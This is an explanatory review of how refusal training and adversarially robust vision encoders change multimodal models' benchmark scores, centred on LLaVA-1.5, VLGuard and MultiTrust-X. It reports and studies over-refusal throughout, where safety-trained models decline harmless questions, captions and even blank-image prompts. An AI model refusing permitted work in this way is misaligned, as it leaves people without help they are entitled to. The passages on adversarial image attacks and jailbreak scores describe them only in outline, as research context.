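# How safety training and adversarial robustness affect truthfulness and perception in multimodal models

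## How multimodal models are built, made safe and scored

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images, and sometimes sound or video, as well as text, and answers in text. Developers make these models safer mainly by training them to decline harmful requests and by training the part that processes images to withstand pictures altered to mislead it. Both kinds of training can lower a model's scores on ordinary tasks such as describing a photograph, reading a sign or answering a factual question. Experiments have given conflicting results on how large that loss is and where in the model it arises.

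The worry is older than multimodal models, and its name, "alignment tax", comes from work on text alone. At Anthropic, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, looked for such a tax by placing fourteen sample conversations with a polite, accurate assistant before each test. On Python coding problems, the smaller models did worse with this prompt, while the two largest did better. At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found that fine-tuning GPT-3 on human preferences lowered its scores on several public language tests. Mixing in updates on the original training text removed much of the loss. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) still uses the term, for damage to a model's handling of longer conversations.

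### One picture through LLaVA-1.5

Most experiments on the multimodal version of this trade-off used the same open model, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built it from public data in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. It is far behind current systems, but its design is simple and it needs little compute (even the 13-billion-parameter version trained in about a day on one eight-processor machine). *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) still uses the LLaVA design to show how simple the architecture of a capable multimodal assistant can be.

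In an invented example, a photograph shows a chef's knife beside a small spice jar on a kitchen counter, and the question is "What does the label on the jar say?" The right answer is "Paprika".

The vision encoder here is a version of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions. It takes in the photograph at 336 by 336 pixels, divides it into a grid of 24 by 24 patches, and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called its features. According to *X-LLaVA* (2024), this produces 576 lists of 1,024 numbers each. A label 30 pixels wide spans only two or three patches, so a word printed on it can easily be lost.

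The next part of the model, as *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) describes it, is the projection layer, a small two-layer network. It converts each list of features into a vector of the kind the language model uses for words. The original LLaVA, described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), did this with a single matrix multiplication, *H* = *WZ*, where *Z* is the features, *W* is the matrix and *H* is the converted vectors.

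The language model, Vicuna-7B, then receives the converted vectors together with the question, as if the picture were a long run of extra words. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), one token joins the answer, and the process repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{image, question}) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid \text{image, question}, x_{<i})$$

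where $x_i$ is the *i*-th token and $x_{<i}$ the tokens before it. "Paprika" has some probability, and so do "The label says paprika", "Salt" and "I'm sorry, I can't help with that". The full set of these probabilities is the model's response distribution.

LLaVA-1.5 was trained in two stages. The first stage adjusted only the projection layer, using 558,000 captioned images. The second adjusted the projection layer and the language model together, using 665,000 examples of instructions and answers. The vision encoder stayed frozen throughout, so a researcher can replace it with a different version of CLIP and leave everything else alone.

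### Training a model to refuse

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. Each example pairs an input, such as the kitchen photograph and its question, with a target answer, such as "Paprika", and training raises the probability of that target token by token. Refusal training can use the same procedure. One hypothetical example pairs the same photograph and the request "How could I hurt my flatmate with what is on this counter?" with the target "I'm sorry, but I can't help with hurting anyone." The wording of the request calls for the refusal, but nothing in the example marks it as the reason. The photograph also shows a knife, so a model trained on many such examples could learn to associate pictures of knives with refusing.

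Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, needs two answers to the same input, one preferred and one not. For the request about the flatmate, the preferred answer $y_w$ would be the refusal and the other, $y_l$, a reply that goes along with the request. The method compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before. For an answer *y* to the input *x*, write

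$$r(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ gives the probabilities of the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ those of the copy. The value is positive if the answer has become more likely since training began and negative if it has become less likely. Training then minimizes, on average over all pairs,

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y_w) - r(y_l)\,]\big)$$

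The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the copy. Each update pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the other answer down, most strongly for pairs the model still ranks the wrong way round. The loss depends only on the gap between $r(y_w)$ and $r(y_l)$, so it can fall because the harmful reply has become rarer, even if the refusal has not become more common.

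Neither method acts on harmful requests alone. Both adjust weights that the model also uses for the question about the jar.

### Small changes to an image

A digital image stores each pixel as colour values from 0 to 255. In an adversarial attack, someone changes these values slightly to make the model fail. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed to any one value, so ε = 4/255 means that each value can move up or down by at most 4. People can hardly see such a change. But when Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues attacked LLaVA-1.5 with this budget in *Robust CLIP* (2024), its score on a standard set of questions about images fell from 74.5 to 0.

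Adversarial training is the usual defence. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as two nested problems:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right]$$

The inner part is a search for the change δ within the budget that most increases the loss *L*, which measures the network's error on image *x* with correct label *y*. The outer part adjusts the network's weights θ to minimize the average worst-case error over the training images. In practice, training alternates between altering a batch of images and updating the weights on the altered versions. For multimodal models, researchers often apply this to the vision encoder alone and then put the resulting encoder into the finished model. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced the label in the formula with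 the original encoder's features.

A network trained this way has more to learn, and Mądry and colleagues found that it had to be much larger to reliably resist strong attacks than to classify ordinary images. Clean performance, the score on unmanipulated images, commonly drops, and a larger training budget tends to make the drop worse. The budget used in a later test can differ from the training budget. For example, Schlarmann and colleagues tested encoders trained at 2/255 against attacks at 4/255.

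### What the scores count

Visual question answering (VQA) accuracy compares a model's answer with answers from people. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) collected ten human answers to each question and scored a model's answer as min(*n*/3, 1), where *n* is the number of people who gave exactly that answer. If seven people wrote "paprika" for the jar, two wrote "spice" and one wrote "pepper", then "paprika" scores 1, "spice" two thirds and "pepper" one third. "The label says paprika" scores 0, because the match must be exact except for capitals, punctuation, articles and how numbers are written. *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)* (2024) notes that VQAv2, the standard collection of everyday questions about photographs, uses this metric. TextVQA applies the same idea to questions that require reading text in the picture, such as the one about the jar.

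Scores on these sets are comparable only within one study. Liu and colleagues reported 78.5 on VQAv2 and 58.2 on TextVQA for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. Schlarmann and colleagues measured 74.5 and 37.1 for the same model with its original encoder. The 21-point gap on TextVQA is bigger than many of the losses researchers attribute to safety training.

*CIDEr* (Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh, 2014) scores a caption by how closely its runs of one to four words match those in captions that people wrote for the same image. Runs that appear across many images count for little, so "spice jar" carries much more weight than "a photo of". Common implementations rescale the result, so it is not a percentage and can exceed 100. LLaVA-1.5, for example, scores 115.5 on COCO photographs in tests by Schlarmann and colleagues. Because CIDEr rewards captions that resemble what most people would write,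 a correct caption loses points if its style is unusual or it includes a cautionary remark.

Hallucination means stating something false or absent from the image. POPE, introduced in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023), tests its simplest form with questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half the questions are about objects that are present and half about absent ones. The absent objects are chosen at random, from the most common objects in the collection, or from those that usually appear alongside what is in the picture, such as a fork for a photograph of a dining table. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) gives the usual size as 500 images for each of the three selection methods, with six questions per image. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models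 via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) still uses the test.

Many papers report POPE as an F1 score, which combines precision (how many of the model's "yes" answers are right) with recall (how many of the present objects get a "yes"). A model that answers "yes" to everything still gets an F1 of about 67, because its precision is one half and its recall is perfect. Li and colleagues found that when the absent objects were chosen at random, the original LLaVA answered "yes" to 95% of the questions and got an F1 of 68.7, with an accuracy of only 54.4%. LLaVA-1.5 scores between 84 and 87 on the three draws, so a fall of 20 points would remove nearly all its advantage over a model that always answers "yes".

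The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. Because refusals can be worded in many ways, *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used other language models to judge whether each response was a refusal. A high rate is good on harmful requests, but on harmless ones it is a fault called over-refusal, unless the model has a reason to decline, such as an unreadable label. Abstention is the broader term for declining a harmless question, whether from caution or uncertainty.

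### Three meanings of "truthfulness"

In everyday speech, a truthful person says what they believe. Someone who misreads the jar and reports "pepper" in good faith is mistaken but not untruthful.

MultiTrust-X, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, defines truthfulness by the errors in the information a model provides, whether they come from the model's own limitations or from misleading input. Its seven truthfulness tasks range from recognizing objects to reasoning about space and time, and include optical illusions and questions that deliberately include a false statement. For tasks with fixed answers, a program matches each response to a label, and the score is accuracy.

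*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a text-only test, treats silence in almost the opposite way. It counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replied "No comment" to all 817 questions would be perfectly truthful. Lin and colleagues therefore scored informativeness as well. Their best model was truthful on 58% of questions, but both truthful and informative on only 21%.

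Training that makes a model decline more often can therefore raise its truthfulness score on TruthfulQA and lower it on MultiTrust-X without changing what the model can see or what it knows. Neither score measures honesty, and Askell and colleagues acknowledged the same problem with their own honesty questions, which they thought tracked capability more closely than their other categories did.

### Three ways a score can fall

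Suppose LLaVA-1.5 answers "Paprika" before safety training and gets full marks, and afterwards gets zero on the same photograph and question.

A safety-trained model may lose points on harmless questions about images because it declines to answer some of them. A reply such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" is marked wrong because it matches no human answer, and a knife in the picture may be enough to trigger it. The refusal rate on harmless questions measures this directly. Scoring only the questions the model answered gives a rough estimate of its remaining ability, but the estimate is too high if the model tends to decline the hard questions.

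A model can also lose points because it answers in a different form or with less care. If asked what a labelled jar contains, it may reply "The jar contains a red spice, commonly used in cooking", which is reasonable but earns nothing. "Salt" also earns nothing, even if the features still carry the lettering and the model guesses from what kitchen jars usually hold. Training data can easily change the form of answers. Liu and colleagues showed that InstructBLIP, an earlier multimodal model trained partly on short answers, replied "yes" when asked to explain in detail whether a scene was unusual. They also got both "The man is wearing a yellow shirt" and "Yellow" from a single model by changing only the instruction about format. If rewording the instruction or using a more lenient judge restores the lost points, the model still had the ability.

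The remaining possibility is that the language model received poorer visual information. An encoder trained to ignore small changes in pixels may also pass on less of the small lettering, and "Parsley", which none of the ten people wrote, may be the best answer the model can produce from the information it receives. If so, rewording the question will not help. Researchers can test this by changing the encoder and keeping the rest of the model fixed, as Schlarmann and colleagues did with an unmanipulated street photograph. With its original encoder, LLaVA described a busy city street filled with people and traffic. With an encoder that had gone through an earlier form of adversarial training, the same language model described a large group of people standing in a parking lot.

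## VLGuard and the claim that safety fine-tuning costs almost nothing

VLGuard is a set of about 3,000 examples for training multimodal models to decline harmful requests about images. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as the first public set of its kind and reported that it made models much safer with little or no loss of general utility. In a study at ICLR 2025, a similar model's average score on ordinary visual questions fell from 64.3 to 42.3 after training on the same examples. Both studies used small open models of the kind in use in 2024, and newer models have reacted differently to the same data.

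### What the examples contain

Zong and colleagues chose 2,000 training images from five existing collections: personal photographs from Flickr, hateful memes, political memes, pictures of things such as weapons and cigarettes, and deceptive advertisements. A version of GPT-4 that accepts images judged whether each one was harmful and wrote the requests and responses. It wrote one request for each harmful image, with a refusal that explains the problem, and two for each harmless image, one that the model should answer and one that it should decline. For a picture of a woman listening to a musician, the harmless question is what her expression suggests, and the target answer is that she seems interested or curious. The harmful request is for personal details about the people in the picture, and the target response is a refusal on privacy grounds.

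Each image therefore contributes one refusal, which makes 2,000 refusals and about 1,000 ordinary answers. The model has to use the request to tell when to refuse a harmless image, because the same picture appears with both outcomes. It doesn't need the request for the harmful images in the training set, since they are always paired with a refusal.

The ordinary answers average 37 words, so VLGuard gives a model little practice at the one-word replies that many benchmarks require.

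### Mixed in or added afterwards

Mixed fine-tuning adds VLGuard to the ordinary visual training data from the start. VLGuard makes up 0.3% of the examples in the second training stage of LLaVA-1.5. Post-hoc fine-tuning starts from a finished model and trains it further on VLGuard plus 5,000 random examples from its original visual training. About a quarter of the combined examples are refusals. This further training took less than an hour on two A100 GPUs for LLaVA-1.5.

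Both recipes worked well on the harmful requests that Zong and colleagues tried. Before safety fine-tuning, LLaVA-1.5 answered 87% of the harmful requests about harmless images in VLGuard's test set and 73% of the requests about harmful images. Afterwards, it answered less than 1% of either. On FigStep, a separate set of 500 harmful image requests, the rate fell from 90% to zero. After training on text-only safety examples, the model still answered 87% of the FigStep requests.

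These rates count a response as an answer unless it contains a stock refusal phrase. A model that used such a phrase in every response would get a perfect safety score, so the case for VLGuard depends heavily on the tests of general utility.

Zong and colleagues reported results on two visual benchmarks, ScienceQA (multiple-choice school science) and VizWiz (questions from blind people about real photographs), and two text benchmarks, MMLU (academic multiple choice) and AlpacaEval (written answers that another model judges). They also used XSTest, which has 250 harmless text questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. The last column below gives the share of XSTest questions that each model answered. All figures are percentages.

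| Model | ScienceQA | VizWiz | MMLU | AlpacaEval | Harmless XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 67.7 | 55.2 | 36.5 | 61.5 | 91.2 |
| post-hoc* | 67.9 | 57.8 | 36.4 | 63.0 | 77.2 |
| mixed | 68.5 | 56.8 | 37.7 | 63.0 | 82.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | 71.6 | 57.5 | 44.7 | 63.3 | 85.2 |
| post-hoc | 70.8 | 57.6 | 44.8 | 63.2 | 77.2 |
| mixed | 71.5 | 59.1 | 46.5 | 65.0 | 84.0 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 57.1 | 53.6 | 41.4 | 38.7 | 88.8 |
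| post-hoc | 57.6 | 54.7 | 41.4 | 42.7 | 81.2 |
| mixed | 59.4 | 54.2 | 41.7 | 46.5 | 84.0 |

*With LoRA, a cheaper method that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights.

### What "almost no cost" rests on

Most scores in the first four columns rose, and the largest fall was 0.8 points. This is good evidence that VLGuard did not damage what ScienceQA and VizWiz measure, but two visual benchmarks are limited support for a broader claim. The paper also lists MMBench and MM-Vet as tests but gives no scores for them, and it does not test captions, hallucination or misleading questions. MultiTrust-X later covered some of these for VLGuard.

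XSTest scores fell in every case, by between 1 and 14 points. However, Vicuna-7B, the text model inside LLaVA-1.5, answers only 74% of the XSTest questions on its own. Visual training had made it more willing to answer, and fine-tuning on VLGuard reversed part of that increase.

Another experiment in the same paper casts more doubt on the claim. When Zong and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on VLGuard alone, without the 5,000 ordinary examples, it answered only 41.6% of the harmless XSTest questions. Yet its average score on ScienceQA and VizWiz was 61.6, compared with 61.4 before the training. So a model can decline more than half of a set of harmless questions while its visual benchmark scores barely change. ScienceQA would count a refusal as wrong, but school science questions apparently rarely trigger one.

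Two other checks used harmless requests from VLGuard's own test set. In one, GPT-4 compared each model's answers with its own reference answers. LLaVA-1.5 won 18.8% of these comparisons originally, 19.0% after post-hoc training and 20.8% with VLGuard mixed into its training data. The win rate is not very sensitive to refusals, because the model already loses about four comparisons in five, and refusing those requests would not lower it. If the original model refused a random tenth of all requests, its win rate would only fall from 18.8% to 16.9%. GPT-4 also wrote the training answers, so the trained models may have scored a little higher by picking up its style.

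In the other check, three people compared answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model between 42% and 55% of the time. The sample had only 30 requests, so this result is compatible with no change or with a moderate loss.

### Visual training weakens earlier refusals

In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied how the earlier step of visual training affects a text model that already refuses harmful requests. They removed every training example that a text safety classifier or an explicit-image detector flagged, then gave Meta's LLaMA-2 Chat 7B the two-stage visual training of LLaVA-1.5.

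Even with this filtered data, the share of harmful text requests that drew an unsafe answer rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. The model's refusal rate on harmless XSTest questions also fell from 68.0% to 19.6%, so it had become more willing to answer. Its average over seven language tests stayed at 51.4, so its general language ability had not declined.

Zong and colleagues had found much the same. LLaVA-1.5 answered 26.5% of the harmful questions in XSTest, compared with 9.5% for Vicuna. When they removed the flagged examples from its training data and retrained it, the rate fell only to 22.5%. The two papers agree that filtering is not enough and that a multimodal model needs safety training of its own.

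Lee and colleagues then tried several kinds of safety training. For SFT, they used VLGuard, either mixed into the second stage of visual training or in a separate stage afterwards. For DPO, they used preference pairs, either text-only ones from SafeRLHF or ones with images from SPA-VL. They started the DPO runs from Tulu-2, which has the same architecture as LLaMA-2 but no earlier preference training, to make the effect of the new pairs easier to isolate.

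The first two columns below show the share of harmful requests that the model answered unsafely, and the third shows the share of harmless XSTest questions that it refused. The last three show accuracy on ordinary visual questions.

| Model | Harmful text | Harmful images | Harmless declined | MMBench | MME | SEED-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 Chat, visual training | 54.4 | 96.2 | 19.6 | 65.3 | 61.2 | 67.1 |
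| VLGuard mixed in | 44.8 | 3.1 | 21.2 | 66.1 | 61.2 | 66.2 |
| VLGuard afterwards | 0.7 | 0.7 | 73.2 | 60.1 | 2.0 | 64.3 |
| Tulu-2, visual training | 64.7 | 95.4 | 14.4 | 66.3 | 63.2 | 66.1 |
| DPO, text pairs | 40.9 | 90.8 | 18.8 | 66.5 | 63.0 | 65.3 |
| DPO, image pairs | 19.5 | 14.0 | 42.0 | 65.3 | 50.2 | 66.4 |

Mixing VLGuard into the training data barely reduced performance here too, which supports Zong and colleagues. But the model still answered nearly half of the harmful text requests. Training on VLGuard afterwards fixed this, but the model then refused almost three quarters of the harmless XSTest questions.

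DPO lowered the visual scores less but also improved safety less. With text-only pairs, the model still gave unsafe answers to nine in ten harmful image requests. Image pairs improved safety much more, but they lowered the MME score by 13 points and nearly tripled refusals of harmless questions.

The SFT and DPO rows start from different language models, but Lee and colleagues removed that confound by repeating the comparison on Vicuna, and they got the same ordering. The average visual score fell from 61.1 to 39.9 when VLGuard fine-tuning was applied afterwards, and to 57.2 with DPO on image pairs. The methods still differ in their data and in how far each update moves the weights (the learning rate for DPO was 40 times smaller than the one they give for their SFT runs), so the result does not show that preference training inherently does less harm to visual scores.

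Lee and colleagues also looked for where the damage occurred inside the model. Earlier work on text models had identified layers 6 to 14 as important for recognizing harmful requests. Freezing these layers during visual training cut unsafe answers to harmful text from 58.6% to 41.3% without lowering the visual scores, but the model still failed on 91.5% of harmful image requests.

They also argued that safety training and visual training pull a model in different directions, because VLGuard changed the model's internal activations much more than extra visual chat data did. However, they measured this on harmful text requests, where a model that has learned to refuse should differ from one that has not, so the result is weak evidence about harmless questions.

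### Averaging a safe model with a useful one

As a remedy, Lee and colleagues proposed weight merging, which needs no further training once two suitable models exist. They took the model with VLGuard training afterwards (weights $\theta_{\text{SL}}$) and a sibling that had instead received 46,000 more conversations about images (weights $\theta_{\text{Chatty}}$). Both descend from the same visually trained model, so each weight in one has a counterpart in the other, and the merged model is a weighted average:

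$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{SL}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{Chatty}}$$

A larger α makes the merged model safer but less accurate. The best balance was at α = 0.4, which combines 40% of the safe model with 60% of the chatty one. This merged model gave unsafe answers to less than 1% of harmful requests, with or without images. Its average visual score was 61.7, compared with 42.3 for the safe model and 64.4 for the chatty one.

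This seems to give most of the benefit with a loss of under three points, but the replication was less favourable. On Vicuna, Lee and colleagues got an average visual score of 49.4 from merging, recovering less than half of the points lost to VLGuard. But merging cut the model's refusals of harmless XSTest questions from 92.8% to 31.1%, close to the original 25.3%.

They also chose α by averaging safety and accuracy on the same benchmarks they then reported, so the 61.7 may be slightly too high. The recovery doesn't show that the safe model had kept its visual ability, since 60% of the merged weights came from a model that had never lost it.

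### Why the two studies disagree

The sharp loss in the ICLR study comes almost entirely from MME. The average of the other two benchmarks, MMBench and SEED-Bench, fell from 66.2 to 62.2. MME questions have two possible answers, and Lee and colleagues scored the replies by exact match. A model that saw nothing and guessed would get about half of them right, so a score of 2% cannot come from poor vision alone. Nearly all the replies must have been in a form that the scoring did not accept, such as refusals or full sentences. Lee and colleagues suggested that the model might have lost knowledge from its visual training. That could explain the loss of a few points on the other two benchmarks, but it could hardly explain the MME score.

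The amount of ordinary data also differed. Refusals make up about 0.3% of the mixed recipe and about 25% of the post-hoc recipe of Zong and colleagues. Lee and colleagues used no ordinary visual examples when they trained a model on VLGuard afterwards, so two thirds of the data in that stage was refusals. Their comparison of mixed and later training therefore changes both the order and the proportion of refusals. The post-hoc results of Zong and colleagues separate the two to some extent. LLaVA-1.5 had its safety training last in both cases, but it answered 81% of harmless XSTest questions when that training included 5,000 ordinary examples, compared with 42% when it didn't. Order seems to matter less than the data mixed with the refusals, which later experiments varied directly.

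Both studies found a steep rise in over-refusal when they used nearly the same recipe, fine-tuning on VLGuard alone after visual training. Their rates are not comparable, because Lee and colleagues measured 25% refusals on XSTest for the original LLaVA-1.5, while Zong and colleagues measured 9%.

Independent tests suggest that the original claim was too optimistic even for mixed training. Ding, Li and colleagues (2025) mixed VLGuard into the training of the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 in *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*. The model's score fell by 2.4 points on MMStar, which uses single images, and by 13.1 points on the part of MMT-Bench with several images per question. They also fine-tuned two stronger models from 2024 on VLGuard after the models' original training. Qwen2-VL-7B lost between 7 and 17 points on three benchmarks, while InternVL2.5-8B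 lost at most 2 points.

Most of the failed responses began with "I'm sorry", so these losses were largely refusals. Ding and colleagues confirmed that the image itself triggered refusals by giving Qwen2-VL the same harmless requests with and without images. It refused 18% of them as plain text, 33% with a fitting picture and 42% with a blank white one. A blank image contains nothing to misperceive, so those extra refusals come from a change in the response distribution.

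Benchmark averages again missed a large change in InternVL2.5. Fine-tuning on VLGuard barely changed its scores, but its refusal rate on MOSSBench, a set of 300 harmless image requests designed to provoke needless caution, rose from 6% to 87%. In *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on VLGuard often refused even to caption harmless photographs from VLGuard itself.

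On a newer model, the loss is no longer limited to certain benchmarks. *SafeGRPO* (2025) used VLGuard as a baseline on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which reasons before it answers. The average over five benchmarks fell from 78.0 to 16.9, and ScienceQA, where Zong and colleagues had seen no loss, fell from 91.9 to 5.6. The paper attributes the drop to overfitting to the safety data and to the model no longer answering in the format that the scoring expects. Format is probably not the whole explanation, because Ding and colleagues rewrote VLGuard with reasoning steps for another reasoning model, MiMo-VL-7B-RL, and the model still lost between 17 and 21 points on three benchmarks.

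VLGuard also raised the refusal rate of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on MOSSBench from 21% to 95%. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares this with its own safety fine-tuning, which raised refusals on the same test from 15.3% to 24.7%. Safety fine-tuning therefore doesn't have to cause as much over-refusal as VLGuard does.

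## Eight safety, robustness and accuracy methods applied to one model

Zhang and colleagues applied eight published methods to one model, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, and scored every version on MultiTrust-X. The VLGuard studies each tested only a few kinds of safety training, on benchmarks of their own choosing. Four of the eight methods are meant to improve safety, two to resist manipulated images, and two to reduce hallucinations. Both of the benchmark's truthfulness scores fell with all eight methods. The more reliable score fell from 54 to 48 with safety training and to about 45 with robust vision encoders. The other fell by 8 to 13 points, probably in large part because the baseline came from a different run.

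### What the benchmark measures

MultiTrust-X covers five aspects of trustworthiness: truthfulness, robustness, safety, fairness and privacy. It has 32 tasks and 28 datasets. Zhang and colleagues adapted 20 of the datasets from existing collections and built the other 8. Each aspect has two scores from 0 to 100, and the overall score is the plain average of all ten. The tasks come from *MultiTrust* (2024), an earlier conference paper in which the same group ranked released models, and MultiTrust-X adds the comparison of methods.

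Seven of the tasks concern truthfulness. Four of them make up the "inherent deficiency" score, which covers mistakes that a model makes without anyone misleading it (despite the name, a higher score is better):

- basic world understanding, such as recognizing objects and scenes, judging whether an object is present and locating it in the image
- advanced cognitive inference, which includes common sense, comparisons, and reasoning about space and time
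- questions about images, with extra instructions in the prompt to guide the model's reasoning
- factual questions in text, with a picture that might help

The other three tasks make up "misguided mistakes". In one, the question about an image contains a false statement. With the kitchen photograph, the question might be why the salt in the jar is red, and a good answer would point out that the label says paprika. Another uses optical illusions and similar confusing pictures. The last pairs a misleading picture with a factual question that the model could answer from text alone.

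Refusing is usually the right response in the safety, fairness and privacy tasks, which account for six of the ten scores. A model that refuses much more often can therefore raise its overall score a lot while becoming less accurate.

### What each method changes

RLAIF-V and VCD aim to reduce hallucination. RLAIF-V is preference training in which open models, rather than people, give feedback on answers. According to *RLAIF-V* (2024), the 7-billion-parameter version cut object hallucination by 80.7% and overall hallucination by 33.7%.

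VCD, short for visual contrastive decoding, leaves the weights alone and changes how the model picks each token. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023) introduced it. The model scores every possible next token twice, once with the real image *v* and once with a copy *v′* full of random noise. It then combines the two scores:

$$s(y) = (1+\alpha)\,\text{logit}(y \mid v, x) - \alpha\,\text{logit}(y \mid v', x)$$

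Here *x* is the text so far, a logit is a token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities, and α sets the strength of the correction. *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) explains that the noise makes the model less certain of what the image shows and brings out more hallucinated content, which the subtraction then penalizes.

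Suppose "Salt" gets a logit of 2.0 with either image, because the model relies on what kitchen jars usually hold. "Paprika" gets 1.8 with the clear image and 0.5 with the noisy one. Ordinary decoding would favour "Salt". With α = 1, "Salt" stays at 2.0 and "Paprika" rises to 3.1.

The benefit of VCD varies by task. In a separate test on LLaVA-1.5, *Retrieval Visual Contrastive Decoding to Mitigate Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared VCD with always choosing the most probable token. VCD raised the MME scores for colour from 65 to 85 and position from 50 to 60, but lowered those for object existence from 105 to 100 and counting from 60 to 56.7.

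FARE, the encoder from Schlarmann and colleagues, and Sim-CLIP are adversarially trained replacements for LLaVA-1.5's original vision encoder.

The four safety methods are VLGuard, SPA-VL, ECSO and ETA. The main comparison appears to use the VLGuard version with 5,000 ordinary examples mixed in, since the jailbreak results match that version's.

SPA-VL supplied the image pairs for Lee and colleagues' DPO runs. It is much larger than VLGuard, with 100,788 preference pairs covering 53 narrow types of harm in 13 categories. An automated process produced all the preferences. Unlike VLGuard's safety examples, the preferred answers are often something other than a plain refusal. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) reported in *SPA-VL* that training on the dataset made models safer and more helpful while maintaining their core capabilities. The SPA-VL results in MultiTrust-X match those of a DPO-trained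 model that its developers had already released.

ECSO and ETA work while the model is answering and need no training. In ECSO (*Eyes Closed, Safety On*, 2024), the model writes an answer and then judges whether it is harmful. If it is, the model describes the image in words and answers again using the description instead of the image, so that refusals learned from text can take effect. *ETA* (2024) checks both the image and the draft answer, using a separate reward model (a network that rates text) for the answer. If the check finds a problem, ETA starts the reply with a phrase that encourages caution, samples several candidates for each sentence and keeps the best.

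### Gains and losses

The table shows six scores for each version of LLaVA-1.5, and higher is better for all six. "Unusual inputs" covers artistic images, pictures from unusual sensors and unfamiliar styles of text. "Attacks" covers images and text manipulated to cause errors, and "jailbreaks" covers attempts to get round a model's refusals.

| Version | Inherent | Misguided | Unusual inputs | Attacks | Jailbreaks | Average of all ten |
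|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.06 | 48.41 | 74.12 | 28.45 | 37.37 | 48.45 |
| RLAIF-V | 50.44 | 38.40 | 70.80 | 37.32 | 56.39 | 55.36 |
| VCD | 52.64 | 39.75 | 75.59 | 29.75 | 28.53 | 45.53 |
| FARE | 45.56 | 35.29 | 63.92 | 75.00 | 45.40 | 50.24 |
| Sim-CLIP | 45.29 | 36.61 | 64.54 | 76.42 | 34.58 | 50.06 |
| VLGuard | 47.95 | 38.75 | 75.54 | 34.44 | 97.63 | 67.40 |
| SPA-VL | 48.05 | 40.31 | 73.75 | 29.57 | 91.82 | 66.03 |
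| ECSO | 51.89 | 38.37 | 74.11 | 31.01 | 59.20 | 50.92 |
| ETA | 51.10 | 39.02 | 73.45 | 32.05 | 74.14 | 55.49 |

VLGuard and SPA-VL made the model far harder to jailbreak. They also raised its score for not leaking private information from 26.78 to 75.16 with VLGuard and 99.32 with SPA-VL. These gains lifted the overall average by 18 to 19 points, even though both truthfulness scores fell.

The robust encoders raised the score under attack from 28 to about 75. They had the lowest inherent scores of all eight methods and lost about 10 points on unusual inputs, where VLGuard and SPA-VL had little effect. Many of those tasks involve describing or answering questions about unfamiliar-looking pictures, so the loss is consistent with poorer visual information.

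RLAIF-V's score for basic world understanding rose from 66.9 to 74.6, as one would hope from a method against hallucination, but its inherent score fell by 3.6 points, so the other three inherent tasks must have lost about 22 points in total. Zhang and colleagues also concluded that neither hallucination method significantly improved resistance to harmful content. VCD's results are consistent with this, but RLAIF-V gained 19 points on jailbreaks and 38 on privacy leakage.

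### Two explanations, neither of them tested

According to Zhang and colleagues, safety methods based mainly on refusal training hurt performance on general tasks because they change the distribution of a model's responses. They also argued that robust vision encoders hurt performance on perception tasks because these encoders tend to give the language model less detailed visual features. They pointed to earlier work that found a similar trade-off between accuracy and robustness in image classifiers.

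Both explanations are plausible, but this experiment tests neither. It compares final scores, which do not separate refusals from lost ability, so a fall from 54 to 48 could equally mean that fine-tuning damaged some of the model's knowledge.

In the task-level results, the model's score for basic world understanding rose from 66.9 to 73.0 after SPA-VL safety training, while its score for advanced inference fell from 61.3 to 52.9. The training therefore had not made the model worse at seeing in general. These results are consistent with either a change in how the model responds or weaker reasoning.

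The encoder swap is more informative because it leaves the language model and its weights unchanged, so the problem must start with the new encoder's features. Those features could be less detailed, or the projection layer could be handling them poorly because it was trained on a different encoder's features. If retraining the projection layer restored the score, that would show the new features were detailed enough.

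### Safety checks that leave the weights alone

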